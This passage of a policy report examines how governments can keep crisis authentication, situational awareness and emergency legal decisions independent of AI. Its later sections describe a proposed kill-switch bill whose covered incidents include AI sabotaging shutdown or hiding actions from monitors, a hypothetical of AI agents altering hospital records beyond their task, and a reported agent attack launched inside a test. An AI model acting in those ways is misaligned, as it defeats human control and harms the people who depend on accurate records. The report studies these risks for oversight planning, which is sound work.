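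A second approver would probably have stopped the alert, since the people nearby knew about the drill. Hawaii later adopted a two-person rule for both tests and live alerts, as the FCC told the Senate. But two people who had heard only the recording might both have believed it, as might two officials who had read the same corrupted AI brief. The delay also suggests that an agency should prepare its cancellation messages as carefully as its orders, and decide who can approve them, because a false "cancel" could do as much harm as a false alarm.

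### The Fairfax exercise

Emergency services had given little thought to these attacks. On 30 January 2025 the Center for AI Policy (2025), a Washington advocacy group, held a tabletop exercise with Fairfax County, Virginia, in which participants talked through an emergency instead of acting it out. Public safety officials, federal agencies and AI experts discussed how AI could disrupt emergency services, including through fake emergency calls that were almost impossible to tell from real ones.

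*Building Resilience to AI's Disruptions to Emergency Response* (Reddish, 2025) reports that before the exercise, 87% of the emergency responders surveyed were only slightly or not at all concerned about AI disrupting their operations. By the end, the overwhelming majority of participants were significantly more worried and thought the disruption could happen within six months. Reddish worked for the organisers, who campaigned for AI regulation and opened the day with presentations on AI's growing abilities. He doesn't give the number of people surveyed or a comparable percentage for after the exercise. The 87% figure is useful evidence that responders saw little need to prepare, but their change of mind is weak evidence about the size of the threat.

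In Reddish's most practical example, a caller uses a clone of the station officer's voice to send a fire crew and their engine across town for training, and then a real fire breaks out near the station. He recommends calling back to confirm any unusual order, which would defeat this trick with a single phone call.

The flood of fake emergency calls is much harder to deal with. A caller to 911 shares no code word with the dispatcher, and may be a frightened stranger whose phone is about to run out of battery. Reddish asks whether a crew should respond to a tenth call about a fire if the first nine were false. Dispatchers can't decide that through authentication, so they have to compare the call with other evidence, such as a camera, a neighbour or a crew already in the area.

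### Is authentication the cheapest function to make AI-free?

There is a good case that authentication is the easiest crisis function to keep independent of AI. An agency loses almost nothing by excluding AI, since comparing codes is already quick and exact. If it receives 40 unusual orders a day and spends three minutes calling back about each, it needs two hours of staff time. Reading 400 incoming reports at the same pace takes 20 hours, and the readers need to understand what they read. Preparing options for a minister, or working out what the law allows, takes expertise as well as time. Only the final choice in command, which needs one named person, is obviously as easy to keep independent.

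Running the system costs more than buying the equipment. Someone has to issue codes, replace lost devices and cancel the keys of people who leave. Login systems that score users' behaviour need a bypass. Staff also have to practise, because a locked device or a missing envelope could delay a genuine order during a crisis.

The work of authentication grows quickly beyond a single government. The foreign ministers and the governor whom the Rubio impersonator contacted would have needed a way to check with the State Department. Embassies can exchange phone numbers and sealed codes in advance, but that takes work with every country and state, and a crisis may involve a company or foreign agency that nobody had put on the list.

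Rank may be a bigger obstacle than money, because a junior engineer has to be willing to hang up on a caller who sounds like an angry minister. Ministers can make this easier by answering call-backs politely in drills and by promising in writing that nobody will suffer for refusing an order that failed the check.

The claim therefore holds for orders between people who can exchange secrets beforehand, and exclusion is the right grade for those orders. It does not hold for reports from the public, because no government can issue keys to everyone who might report a fire. Those reports supply much of what officials know about an emergency.

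## Situational awareness: knowing what is happening

Most officials in a crisis never see the fire or flood they are managing. They depend on calls, photographs, sensor readings and other people's reports, which staff have to condense into a briefing a minister can read in five minutes. AI is very good at parts of this work, but its mistakes are hard to notice because the people who might catch them are often relying on the same AI output.

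### From field report to briefing

Suppose a river floods a small town and a volunteer leaves a voice message in Polish. The volunteer reports that the bridge on Mill Lane is safe to cross on foot but not by car, and that about thirty people are sheltering in the school on the far side, two of whom need oxygen. Before a minister hears any of this, the message has to be collected, translated, filtered, merged with other reports, used in forecasts and summarized.

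At the collection stage, AI turns recordings into text and picks out damaged buildings in satellite and drone images. SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), a review by European science academies for the European Commission, finds that AI can process images at a speed and scale people cannot match. But a wrong transcript usually reads as smoothly as a right one, so few people will check it against the recording. Missing reports can also mislead, because a village whose phones have been cut off by a flood looks undamaged on the map.

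Translation takes seconds, but errors can be hard to spot. If a Polish message saying "safe to cross on foot" is translated as "safe to cross", the English reads normally, and a duty officer who doesn't read Polish has no reason to doubt it. The Ohio dispatchers were in the same position with texts in Arabic and Nepali.

Filtering removes duplicates and moves urgent messages to the top. But a model might rank a volunteer's message below fifty frantic calls about flooded cellars because the volunteer sounds calm. Staff work from the top of the list and may never reach it.

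Merging combines reports about the same place. AI can match a photograph, a call and a river gauge reading, but it might also mistake reports of thirty people at each of two schools for a single group of thirty. A ranking of places by need may have no correct answer to check against. SAPEA describes a study of Burkina Faso that used the same data to rank communes by social vulnerability in two ways. Many communes that were among the most vulnerable under one method were among the least vulnerable under the other. An official who saw only one of the finished maps would not know how much the ranking depended on the method.

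A forecasting model then predicts where the water will go. SAPEA warns that such models can be overconfident when conditions differ from those in their training data. If builders have raised a road since the last flood, the forecast for the school could be wrong, and nobody would know until the water arrived.

Finally, AI condenses several hundred reports into two pages. A brief that reads "Mill Lane bridge open, school in use as shelter" is nearly true, but it leaves out that ambulances can't cross the bridge and that some people in the shelter need oxygen. A minister can question a doubtful sentence but is unlikely to ask about facts the brief omits.

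Small error rates add up over six steps. If each step keeps a fact intact 98% of the time, and the errors are independent, only 89% of facts arrive intact. Out of 400 reports with one important fact each, about 46 would lose or change it.

People distort messages too. SAPEA cites research that described human-written humanitarian situation reports as "fundamentally confused". But when people pass on the message, the person who took the volunteer's call may remember the oxygen. Different people also forget different things, whereas a single model may leave out the same kind of detail in every town.

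### When one model writes, summarises and checks

Jensen, Riposo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, found AI assistants built into the software that emergency operations centres use (*AI and the Future of Emergency Management*, 2026). These assistants summarise incident data, draft situation reports and answer questions. An agency could easily end up using one family of models to write the field reports, summarise them and check the summary.

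In the flood, the field app writes "Mill Lane bridge passable", and the summary turns this into "Mill Lane bridge open". The checking model finds that the summary agrees with the written reports and approves it. A perfect checker would probably have done the same, because the mistake is in the written report and only the original recording would reveal it.

The checker may also miss the same things as the summariser, since even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. If a model treated the oxygen as a minor detail when writing the summary, it may do so again when checking for omissions.

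An error in one brief can spread to later reports, which then seem to confirm it. Suppose an evening brief wrongly says a bridge is open. The next morning, five field teams write their reports in an app that fills in the background from that brief. All five reports describe the bridge as open, so the new summary cites five sources. Intelligence analysts call this circular reporting, where several reports seem independent but come from one source. AI makes it harder to spot because it can word each copy differently.

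An agency can avoid relying on AI to check AI-written text by keeping the original recording or photograph attached to each report and marking any text that AI wrote. Staff can count original observers instead of reports, and call two or three of them before each briefing. No published test seems to have measured how well a model checks summaries of emergency reports written by a model from the same family. An agency that relies on such checks should first test them on reports containing deliberate errors.

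### How far emergency managers already rely on AI

Jensen and colleagues at RAND surveyed the American market for AI products between October 2025 and March 2026. They used language models to search for products and collect details, and people to verify the results. They found 1,179 products from 717 companies and sorted them into 45 tasks. The category that covers situational awareness, hazard monitoring and information sharing had the most products, with 241 designed for emergency management and nearly 300 others.

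About 78% of all the products need a continuous internet connection, and only 10% can work fully offline, so a storm that cuts internet access could also cut off an agency's information about the storm. Most companies don't advertise round-the-clock technical support. Most situational awareness products also supply only one kind of information, such as weather or satellite images, so staff still have to combine the feeds.

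The RAND study shows which AI tools are for sale but does not itself measure how much offices use them or how well they work. It takes its adoption figures from a 2025 survey by Argonne National Laboratory, which found that 11% of local emergency management offices and 11% of state offices had their own AI. Fewer than a quarter of local offices had access to any AI, compared with 58% of state offices.

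Use has probably grown since then, and the survey may have missed some of it. In RAND's podcast *Can AI Change How We Deal with Disasters?* (2026), Jensen cites anecdotal evidence that emergency managers are now experimenting widely with AI, especially language models. Her co-author Glen Woodbury adds that managers don't always realise their forecasting, mapping and translation tools contain AI.

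*Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026), a companion report, draws on workshops and interviews with 49 people from 37 organisations. Emergency managers from 14 jurisdictions named situational awareness as a persistent challenge more often than any other function. "We're still hand jamming that information and it's 2026," one county official said. Some participants still use Microsoft Access and Excel, which would count as AI-free. Others use language models to combine information, take notes, translate and plan responses. One official had used a model to prepare a federal disaster declaration request in hours instead of days. Some participants worried that less experienced staff would miss errors in the output.

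These were invited participants in a project that promotes AI for emergency management, so their answers show how people use AI but not how many do. SAPEA's main assessment, which a small expert group completed in under six months, gives no adoption figures. SAPEA concludes that AI works best on well-defined tasks with plenty of data, such as monitoring floods and wildfires, and is not yet well suited to new or highly varied situations. It found little research on language models in crises and no evidence on how much human control different crisis tasks need.

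Many offices can probably still work without AI, because they adopted it recently or not at all. But according to Greenberg and Anderson, more than half of local emergency management agencies have at most one full-time employee. If that person starts relying on AI to read the reports, nobody else will keep up the skill.

### How often AI summaries go wrong

The largest test of how AI handles news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published in October 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists assessed more than 3,000 AI answers to questions about the news. The German broadcaster DW, which took part, reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems, and 20% contained major factual errors.

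The assistants were ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to the full report by the EBU and BBC, 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant sourcing problem, compared with less than 25% for each of the others. Companies have since replaced the models behind these services, so the percentages are a poor guide to how the services perform now. The test also differed from briefing a minister, because the assistants had to find their own sources instead of summarising reports that staff had given them.

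A newer test had better results. In August 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. Every chatbot caught the falsehood (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims but the AI summaries above search results did worse. An agency therefore can't assume that a briefing tool is reliable just because a chatbot from the same company did well.

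Neither test measured what an AI leaves out when it summarises a long set of reports, and such omissions may be the most dangerous error in a brief. An agency can measure them itself by having two officers read fifty reports from a past emergency, list the facts a minister would have needed, and then count how many appear in the AI's brief. The officers should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and include some reports from an unusual emergency.

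### A picture that stopped the trains

False reports can change operations even when nobody fully believes them. On the night of 3 December 2025, a small earthquake shook Lancashire in northern England. A picture then appeared on social media that seemed to show serious damage to Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. BBC News reported that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, learned of the picture at about half past midnight and stopped trains over the bridge while staff inspected it. The picture was a hoax, probably made with AI. The line fully reopened at around 2 a.m., and 32 passenger and freight trains were late.

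Network Rail was right to stop the trains. The earthquake was real, so the damage in the picture was plausible, and wrongly assuming the bridge was sound could have killed people. A BBC journalist ran the picture through an AI chatbot, which identified parts that someone might have altered. This was a useful warning, but the railway still needed somebody to inspect the bridge.

Someone who wanted to disrupt the response to a real emergency could post pictures that appear to show damage to twenty bridges. Inspectors would then have to choose which to visit first, and might reach the one with real damage last. A list of people who live or work near each bridge would help, since a phone call takes less time than an inspection.

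### Weather forecasting: two methods side by side

Weather services are the best working example of parallel capacity because they already run AI forecast models alongside conventional ones. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move through it. An AI model learns patterns from decades of past weather. It typically takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and then uses that prediction to forecast the next six hours, and so on.

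The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model in February 2025. In July it added a version that produces a set of forecasts, called an ensemble. ECMWF reported that AIFS was up to 20% better on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones, and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. The physics-based model gives finer detail, with grid points about 9 km apart, compared with roughly 30 km for AIFS.

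The US weather service introduced three AI-based systems in December 2025. Its parent agency, NOAA, gave these early results:

| System | Computing needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIGFS, a single AI forecast | 0.3% of the physics-based equivalent | Better on many measures, but worse on the strength of tropical cyclones |
| AIGEFS, 31 AI forecasts | 9% of the physics-based equivalent | Stays useful 18 to 24 hours further ahead |
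| HGEFS, 31 AI and 31 physics-based forecasts | Needs both ensembles | Better than either ensemble alone on most measures |

The older method is worth keeping even if the AI never fails, because the combined system uses it to improve the forecast every day. This also makes it much easier to fund than a backup that sits unused.

The AI models also depend on the older method for their starting conditions. Satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations measure the weather, but their measurements contain gaps and errors. Forecasters fill the gaps by combining the measurements with a short physics-based forecast, a process called data assimilation. Both kinds of model start from the resulting complete snapshot of the atmosphere, and AI models have mostly learned from an archive of such snapshots. If ECMWF scrapped its physics-based model to save computing time, its AI model would lose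 its usual starting point. Researchers have built AI systems that forecast directly from measurements, but those systems still need the measurements.

Both models start from the same snapshot, so if a faulty satellite distorts it, both may be wrong in the same way. Their agreement therefore doesn't fully confirm a forecast.

AI and conventional weather models are more independent of each other when the weather is unlike anything in the records. In 2025, Sun and colleagues removed all the strongest tropical cyclones from an AI model's training data, and the model then failed to predict such storms. It could predict them if it had learned from similar storms in another ocean. SAPEA notes that conventional models are often better at forecasting events that differ from past patterns, and recommends combining the two.

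Crisis teams can't copy everything about this arrangement. Forecasters find out within days which model was right, so they learn when to trust each one, whereas a team that briefs ministers may never find out what its summary left out. But weather services show that the independent method can be ordinary software that staff use every day instead of saving it for a breakdown.

### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

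The United States looks for confirmation of a missile attack from two sensors that work on different physical principles, a rule known as dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect the heat of rocket engines soon after launch. Ground radars later bounce radio waves off the missiles in flight. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket engine to a satellite, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. Three false alarms during the Cold War show why such confirmation matters.

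On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft took off before officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. On 3 June 1980, screens showed missiles in numbers that kept changing, and bomber crews started their engines. A 46-cent computer chip had failed, and the sensors had again detected no attack.

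On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system wrongly reported one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported the alert as a false alarm. Soviet radars never confirmed any missiles. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off high clouds had caused the satellites' error.

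A second kind of sensor could expose the Soviet mistake, but the American alarms arose in the computers between the sensors and the commanders. Two sensors would have helped little if officers could see their data only through those computers. An AI system that merges satellite and radar data into one display would also sit between sensors and commanders, as the faulty chip did, so officers need a way to ask each station directly what it has detected.

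Civilian agencies can apply the same principle, using checks that don't require a model to interpret the result. A river gauge and a person on the bank are two independent sources, while three news sites that carry the same photograph count as only one. In the hospital case, the crisis team could ask a pharmacist to compare a few patients' electronic prescriptions with paper copies. An engineer could check whether the AI agents are still active by looking at the data centre's electricity meter and the record from an ordinary firewall.

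Waiting for a second source to confirm a warning delays the decision. Radar confirms a missile minutes after the satellite detects it, and the leader may have few minutes to spare. In most civilian emergencies, there is time to confirm by phone before making an irreversible decision.

### Can people read enough?

Critics can reasonably object that no human team can read every message that arrives in a modern crisis. If 50,000 messages come in on one day and each takes twenty seconds to read, reading them all takes about 278 hours, or the full eight-hour shifts of 35 people. Greenberg and Anderson found emergency managers already overwhelmed, including a rural official who described constantly filtering "white noise". Without AI, the team would leave most messages unread, and some of those could be from people in danger.

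Some evidence suggests that AI helps with situational awareness. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, the relief organisation Rescue Global used a system from the ORCHID research project. Volunteers and machine learning sorted incoming reports and placed them on a map, which helped responders find blocked roads and people in need. SAPEA credits the system with helping to save lives, though Nick Jennings, who led ORCHID, was a member of SAPEA's working group.

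But much of the volume is repetition, as with the crash calls in New Orleans. Ordinary software can remove exact duplicates, group messages by postcode and plot river levels. Staff can then read a random sample. Reading 400 of the 50,000 messages would take a little over two hours, and staff could then estimate the share that mention a power cut to within about five percentage points. But the sample would almost certainly miss a vital message that appeared only once.

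So the objection is right about finding individual people in a large volume of messages. An agency that lost its AI would have to accept missing some of those people or get help from elsewhere. For satellite images of a whole country, there may be no human substitute, and the agency should record this as an irreducible dependency.

A leader's decision usually rests on a small number of facts. To decide whether to evacuate a town during a flood, a minister needs to know how high the water is, how fast it is rising, which roads are passable and who cannot move without help. Even if 50,000 messages arrive, a small team can confirm the ten most important facts while an AI searches all the messages.

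### A minimum picture without AI

A minimum picture needs a few trusted reporters, a fixed set of questions and a log. The reporters could be the duty managers of hospitals, power and water companies, police control rooms and local emergency offices. They should know what a normal night looks like, and the team should have met them and exchanged a way to authenticate calls. Twenty might be enough for a region. Every two hours, an officer rings each one and asks:

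1. What has changed since the last call?
2. How many people are dead, injured, missing or cut off?
3. Which services have stopped, and which are about to?
4. What will you need in the next six hours?
5. How do you know: did you see it, did someone tell you, or did you read it on a screen?

The last question stops AI-generated information from getting back into the reports unnoticed. A hospital manager who gives casualty figures by telephone isn't an independent source if the figures come from an AI dashboard, so the officer would ask for a count from the wards.

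The log can be a spreadsheet on a local computer or a sheet of paper. Each line has the time, place, reporter, basis for the claim and the reporter's own words. Staff add corrections as new lines instead of changing old ones, so anyone can see what the team knew when the minister decided. A printed map with pins shows where the problems are, and a short brief lists what the team has confirmed, what it doubts and where it has no information.

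At six minutes a call, twenty calls take two hours, so one person would be on the phone the whole time. Covering three shifts a day takes four or five people, and about twice as many if somebody else keeps the log and writes the brief. A national or state agency could do this for FEMA's 30 days. A town with one emergency manager might call five reporters every four hours and share the work with neighbouring towns.

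The picture would have serious gaps. It would miss villages with no reporter, families who can't speak the reporter's language, and anything that happens between calls. It could also miss a slow poisoning in which hundreds of people have mild symptoms but no single hospital notices a pattern. Every reporter might also miss an intruder who steals data without disrupting a service. The method is reasonable, but no agency seems to have published a test comparing it with an AI-assisted picture.

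For most emergencies, a kept fallback is the right grade, and an agency can start the calls when it loses or distrusts its AI. Monthly drills should compare the brief produced from these calls with the AI's brief for the same hours. Any difference is a reason to call the person who was there, and may reveal silent degradation before a real emergency does.

A fallback is not enough for orders to contain an AI system, because the facts behind those orders must also be gathered without AI. The agency needs to continuously collect a small set of AI-free data, such as power use, network traffic and reports from named engineers. A team that starts collecting this data only after it becomes suspicious won't know what the normal readings were.

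## Legal decisions: who decides what the law allows

Once officials know what is happening, they have to work out what the law lets them do. In a crisis, governments need to take legal steps they seldom take in normal times, and most of these take away somebody's freedom, property or business.

| Legal act | Example of who may do it | Example of a check |
|---|---|---|
| Make emergency regulations | UK: the King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if waiting would cause serious delay | The regulations lapse seven days after ministers present them unless Parliament approves |
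| Quarantine a traveller | US: federal health officials | The order must state the facts in writing, and officials must reassess it within 72 hours |
| Seize property | US: officials whom Congress has authorised | In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize steel mills |
| Order a company to withdraw an AI model | EU: the European Commission, for general-purpose models | The company can go to the EU's courts |
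| Free someone held unlawfully | A judge | A higher court |

Powers to stop an AI service are the least developed. Perez studied 1,213 recorded cases of harm from AI and found 632 in which a stop was possible in principle but either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. In 506 of these, only the authority was missing, though that figure depends partly on counting deepfakes shared on platforms as legal gaps. For AI agents, the technology was missing more often (30 cases) than the authority (5 cases).

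Each legal act involves researching the law, drafting the document, deciding whether to act, and giving reasons. The law generally lets any person or tool help with research and drafting. It usually reserves the decision for a particular person, and the reasons given must be the ones that person acted on.

### Powers that belong to a person

During the Second World War, an official at Britain's Ministry of Works signed an order taking over a factory owned by the food company Carltona. The company objected that the law gave this power to the ministry's commissioners, who had never considered the matter. In 1943 the Court of Appeal upheld the order. It reasoned that ministers have too much work to make every decision themselves, so a suitable official can decide for them, and the minister answers to Parliament for the result.

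Some decisions are too serious to delegate. In 1973 a junior minister approved the detention without trial of Gerry Adams, later the leader of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the detention was unlawful because the law had required the Secretary of State to consider the case personally. The court quashed Adams's convictions for trying to escape. In 2023 Parliament legislated to undo the ruling's effect on old detention orders, but the case shows that a court can find an order invalid 47 years later because the wrong person signed it.

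An AI system isn't an official, and no English court seems to have treated one as an official. But legislatures can authorise computers to make decisions. A British statute from 1998 lets a computer make many social security decisions if an official is responsible for operating it. An agency that wants AI to decide anything in an emergency would therefore need a law authorising it.

A signature may not be enough either. In 2018 an Australian appeal court considered a computer-generated letter from the tax office that appeared to waive some of a taxpayer's interest. The majority held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to do so. An emergency order that an official signed without considering it might be open to the same challenge.

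American law adds a limit that matters when a company supplies the AI. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that agencies can normally delegate their powers to their own staff, but not to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it. They can still take outside advice. A homeland security official may therefore read a commercial model's analysis of an order, but would have a weak legal basis for adopting whatever the model recommended.

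### Reasons that a court can test

American courts generally judge an agency's order on the reasons the agency gave when it acted. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, though fairness or a particular statute often requires them. Reasons let the person affected decide whether to challenge the order and let a judge check whether the official considered the right things.

*The Automated State* (2024) reports critics' warning that opaque government systems cannot meet basic demands for reasons. Language models can write a page of reasons for almost any decision, but if an official decides first and then asks a model to justify the decision, those reasons may have little to do with why the official acted. A sensible test is whether the official could explain the decision to a judge by telephone without looking at the AI's draft.

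People also withhold reasons when AI is not involved. The US government never published the June 2026 directive that took Anthropic's models offline or stated its legal basis, according to Perez, and it disclosed no specific national security finding. Anthropic could argue that the order was mistaken, but it could not respond to specific findings because it had not seen any.

### The right to human review

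Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. An emergency statute could therefore allow automated quarantine decisions if it protected people's rights in some other way.

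An agency may not escape the rule by adding a person at the end, even though the rule covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the EU's top court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to lend. By the same reasoning, an AI's list of people to quarantine might count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it.

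For uses it classes as high-risk, the EU AI Act requires AI systems to be designed so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July delayed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The new date for uses listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For high-risk AI built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

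Annex III of the EU AI Act includes AI that helps judges research the law and apply it to the facts. It doesn't include AI that helps a ministry's lawyers do the same work for a minister, and the Act exempts systems used only for national security. So even after 2027, a government lawyer drafting an emergency order may be using a tool that the oversight rules don't cover.

### What the human is there to do

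Lawmakers often require human review without saying what the reviewer should achieve. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) identifies nine jobs a person might have. The examples below apply them to an agency that uses AI to draft quarantine orders.

| Job | Example |
|---|---|
| Correction | A lawyer notices that an order names the wrong person |
| Resilience | Lawyers write the orders when the AI is unavailable |
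| Justification | An official explains an order to a court |
| Dignity | Someone facing quarantine can put their case to another person |
| Accountability | A named official answers for a wrongful detention |
| Stand-in | A signature shows that the agency has done something about the risk of error |
| Friction | The time review takes limits how many people the agency can detain in a day |
| "Warm body" | The agency keeps its lawyers employed |
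| Interface | A nurse explains the order to the family |

Only resilience requires people who can do the work without AI. An official who signs 300 AI-drafted orders in an afternoon may satisfy a rule requiring human involvement, but will probably correct very few of them. Crootof and colleagues suggest that a person can fairly be held responsible if they have the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. Officials usually have less information and time in a crisis. Without them, the official may become what other researchers call a "liability sponge", blamed for a result they could not have changed.

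Human review of automated decisions may add little. Michigan used an automated system called MIDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of its fraud findings were wrong when no human had reviewed them, and 44% were wrong when one had. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure the effect of review, but a 44% error rate would be intolerable for detention orders.

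In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by an algorithm, some emphasise that officials may depart from its advice, and others require "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three approaches rely on checks that people generally can't perform. People tend to defer to algorithms, as in the automation-bias experiments, and are often wrong when they override them. The policies can also make matters worse because they make a faulty system look safe.

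Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not adopt the system without democratic approval. That process is far too slow for a crisis, so agencies would have to complete it beforehand. American policy seems to be moving in the opposite direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) observes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

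### Robodebt and Horizon

Two scandals involving ordinary software show what happens when officials and courts give a computer's output legal force without checking it.

Australia used its Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019 to find people who had received too much in benefits. The scheme spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost their job and correctly reported no income while on benefits from January to June. Averaging would give them an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, and the scheme would treat the income missing from their reports as evidence of a debt. The person then had to prove that the debt was wrong, often with payslips from years before.

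The government conceded in November 2019 that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the averaging might not be consistent with the law, but officials went ahead anyway. Lawyers who can work without AI therefore offer no protection if the people in charge ignore them.

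In the English scandal, more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on evidence from Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. A 1984 statute had required prosecutors to show that a computer was working properly before using its records in a criminal trial. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, as the Post Office was introducing Horizon. Courts then presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't.

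The defendants found it very hard to produce such evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu, which built the system, held the records of its faults. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions by statute. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption.

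Neither system used modern AI, and the Robodebt error was simple enough to find by reading the rule. An error in a trained model would be harder to trace. Someone whom an AI wrongly listed for quarantine would face the same burden of proof, because they too would need records held by the agency or its supplier. It's also unclear what it would mean to presume that a language model is "working properly" when it can give two different answers to the same question. A safer rule for emergencies would require the government to show why it believed the output.

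### Invented citations

Language models can produce references to cases and studies that do not exist, and some of these have appeared in official documents. In July 2025 two American federal judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. Wingate's ruling, an urgent order blocking a Mississippi law, named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. Neals's ruling included quotations that did not appear in the cases it cited. Each judge later told the Senate that someone on his staff had used AI and that the draft had gone out without the usual checks.

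In early 2026 India's Supreme Court took up a property case in which a trial judge had relied on four rulings that AI had invented. A higher court had let the decision stand because it considered the legal reasoning sound. But the Supreme Court said that a decision based on fake rulings would be misconduct and not merely an error.

Government reports have had the same problem. The White House's *Make America Healthy Again* report of May 2025 cited several studies that did not exist. Later that year, the consultancy Deloitte refunded part of the roughly A$440,000 the Australian government had paid for a report on an automated system for penalising jobseekers. Deloitte had used AI in preparing the report, which included an invented quotation from the Robodebt court case.

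Newer models may invent fewer citations, but a lawyer can check for invented ones without AI by looking up each case in an ordinary database. At two minutes each, thirty citations take an hour. Checking whether each case supports the argument takes much longer. The lawyer also has to know the subject well enough to notice a relevant case that the model left out.

### Suspending the model that the lawyers use

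The hardest legal decision for a government that relies on AI may be whether to order its own supplier to stop. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) shows what such a power could look like. It would apply to companies whose AI cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. These companies would have to be able to cut off a particular user or shut down the whole system.

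The Secretary of Homeland Security could order either step after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Examples include an AI sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitoring system, pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, or unintentionally causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, so 25 days of defiance could cost the smallest covered company a year's revenue from the system.

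The bill is not law. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reports that it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it.

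Suppose the bill were law and the hospitals with missing prescription records were American. At half past six, officials learn that AI agents may have altered the records. Their lawyers normally use the same model to research and draft, and the Secretary wants an answer by eleven.

The first difficulty is the word "may", because the Secretary must determine that an incident has occurred, and the engineer knows only that the agents had access. Until there is better evidence, officials could ask the company to suspend the agents and the hospitals to cancel the agents' logins, neither of which needs a federal order. If an engineer then finds that the agents changed records nobody had asked them to touch, the Secretary has a reasonable basis for an order.

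The order must also be proportionate. Suspending the agents' access to hospital systems would interrupt far fewer people than shutting down the model, and would leave the lawyers' drafting service running. But the lawyers should stop using that service for this decision as soon as the engineer calls. If its draft left out the narrower option, nobody could tell whether the omission was an ordinary mistake. The draft order would also pass through the system it was meant to restrain, which might give a misbehaving agent advance notice.

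The lawyers can do this work by hand if they have prepared. They need a printed copy of the statute, a list of the companies it covers, a template order and phone numbers for the Commerce Department and the intelligence director, whom the Secretary must consult. One lawyer can argue for the order and another against it, using facts that engineers and pharmacists have confirmed directly. The Secretary then writes a few sentences explaining the choice. A team that has practised can finish in four and a half hours, though the time is tight.

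The work doesn't end when the Secretary signs.

| Step | Deadline in H.R. 9917 | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|
| The company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | It stays in force |
| The Secretary answers | Five days after the request | Silence counts as refusal |
| The company petitions the federal appeals court in Washington | 60 days after the order | The bill does not provide for an automatic pause |

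If the Secretary has shut down the whole model, government lawyers could spend the first week answering the company's objections without the AI tool they normally use, and then have to prepare for court. A fallback for legal work therefore has to last for weeks.

Perez points out that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for resuming service. He proposes that every emergency order state its reasons, expire unless officials show that it is still needed, and specify what would allow the system to restart. The lawyers can put all of this in their template without waiting for Congress.

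The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast notes that OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face inside a test, using a model the company had not released. The bill might therefore have given the Secretary no power to stop that attack, even though the attack prompted the bill.

### Could AI make emergency law faster and fairer?

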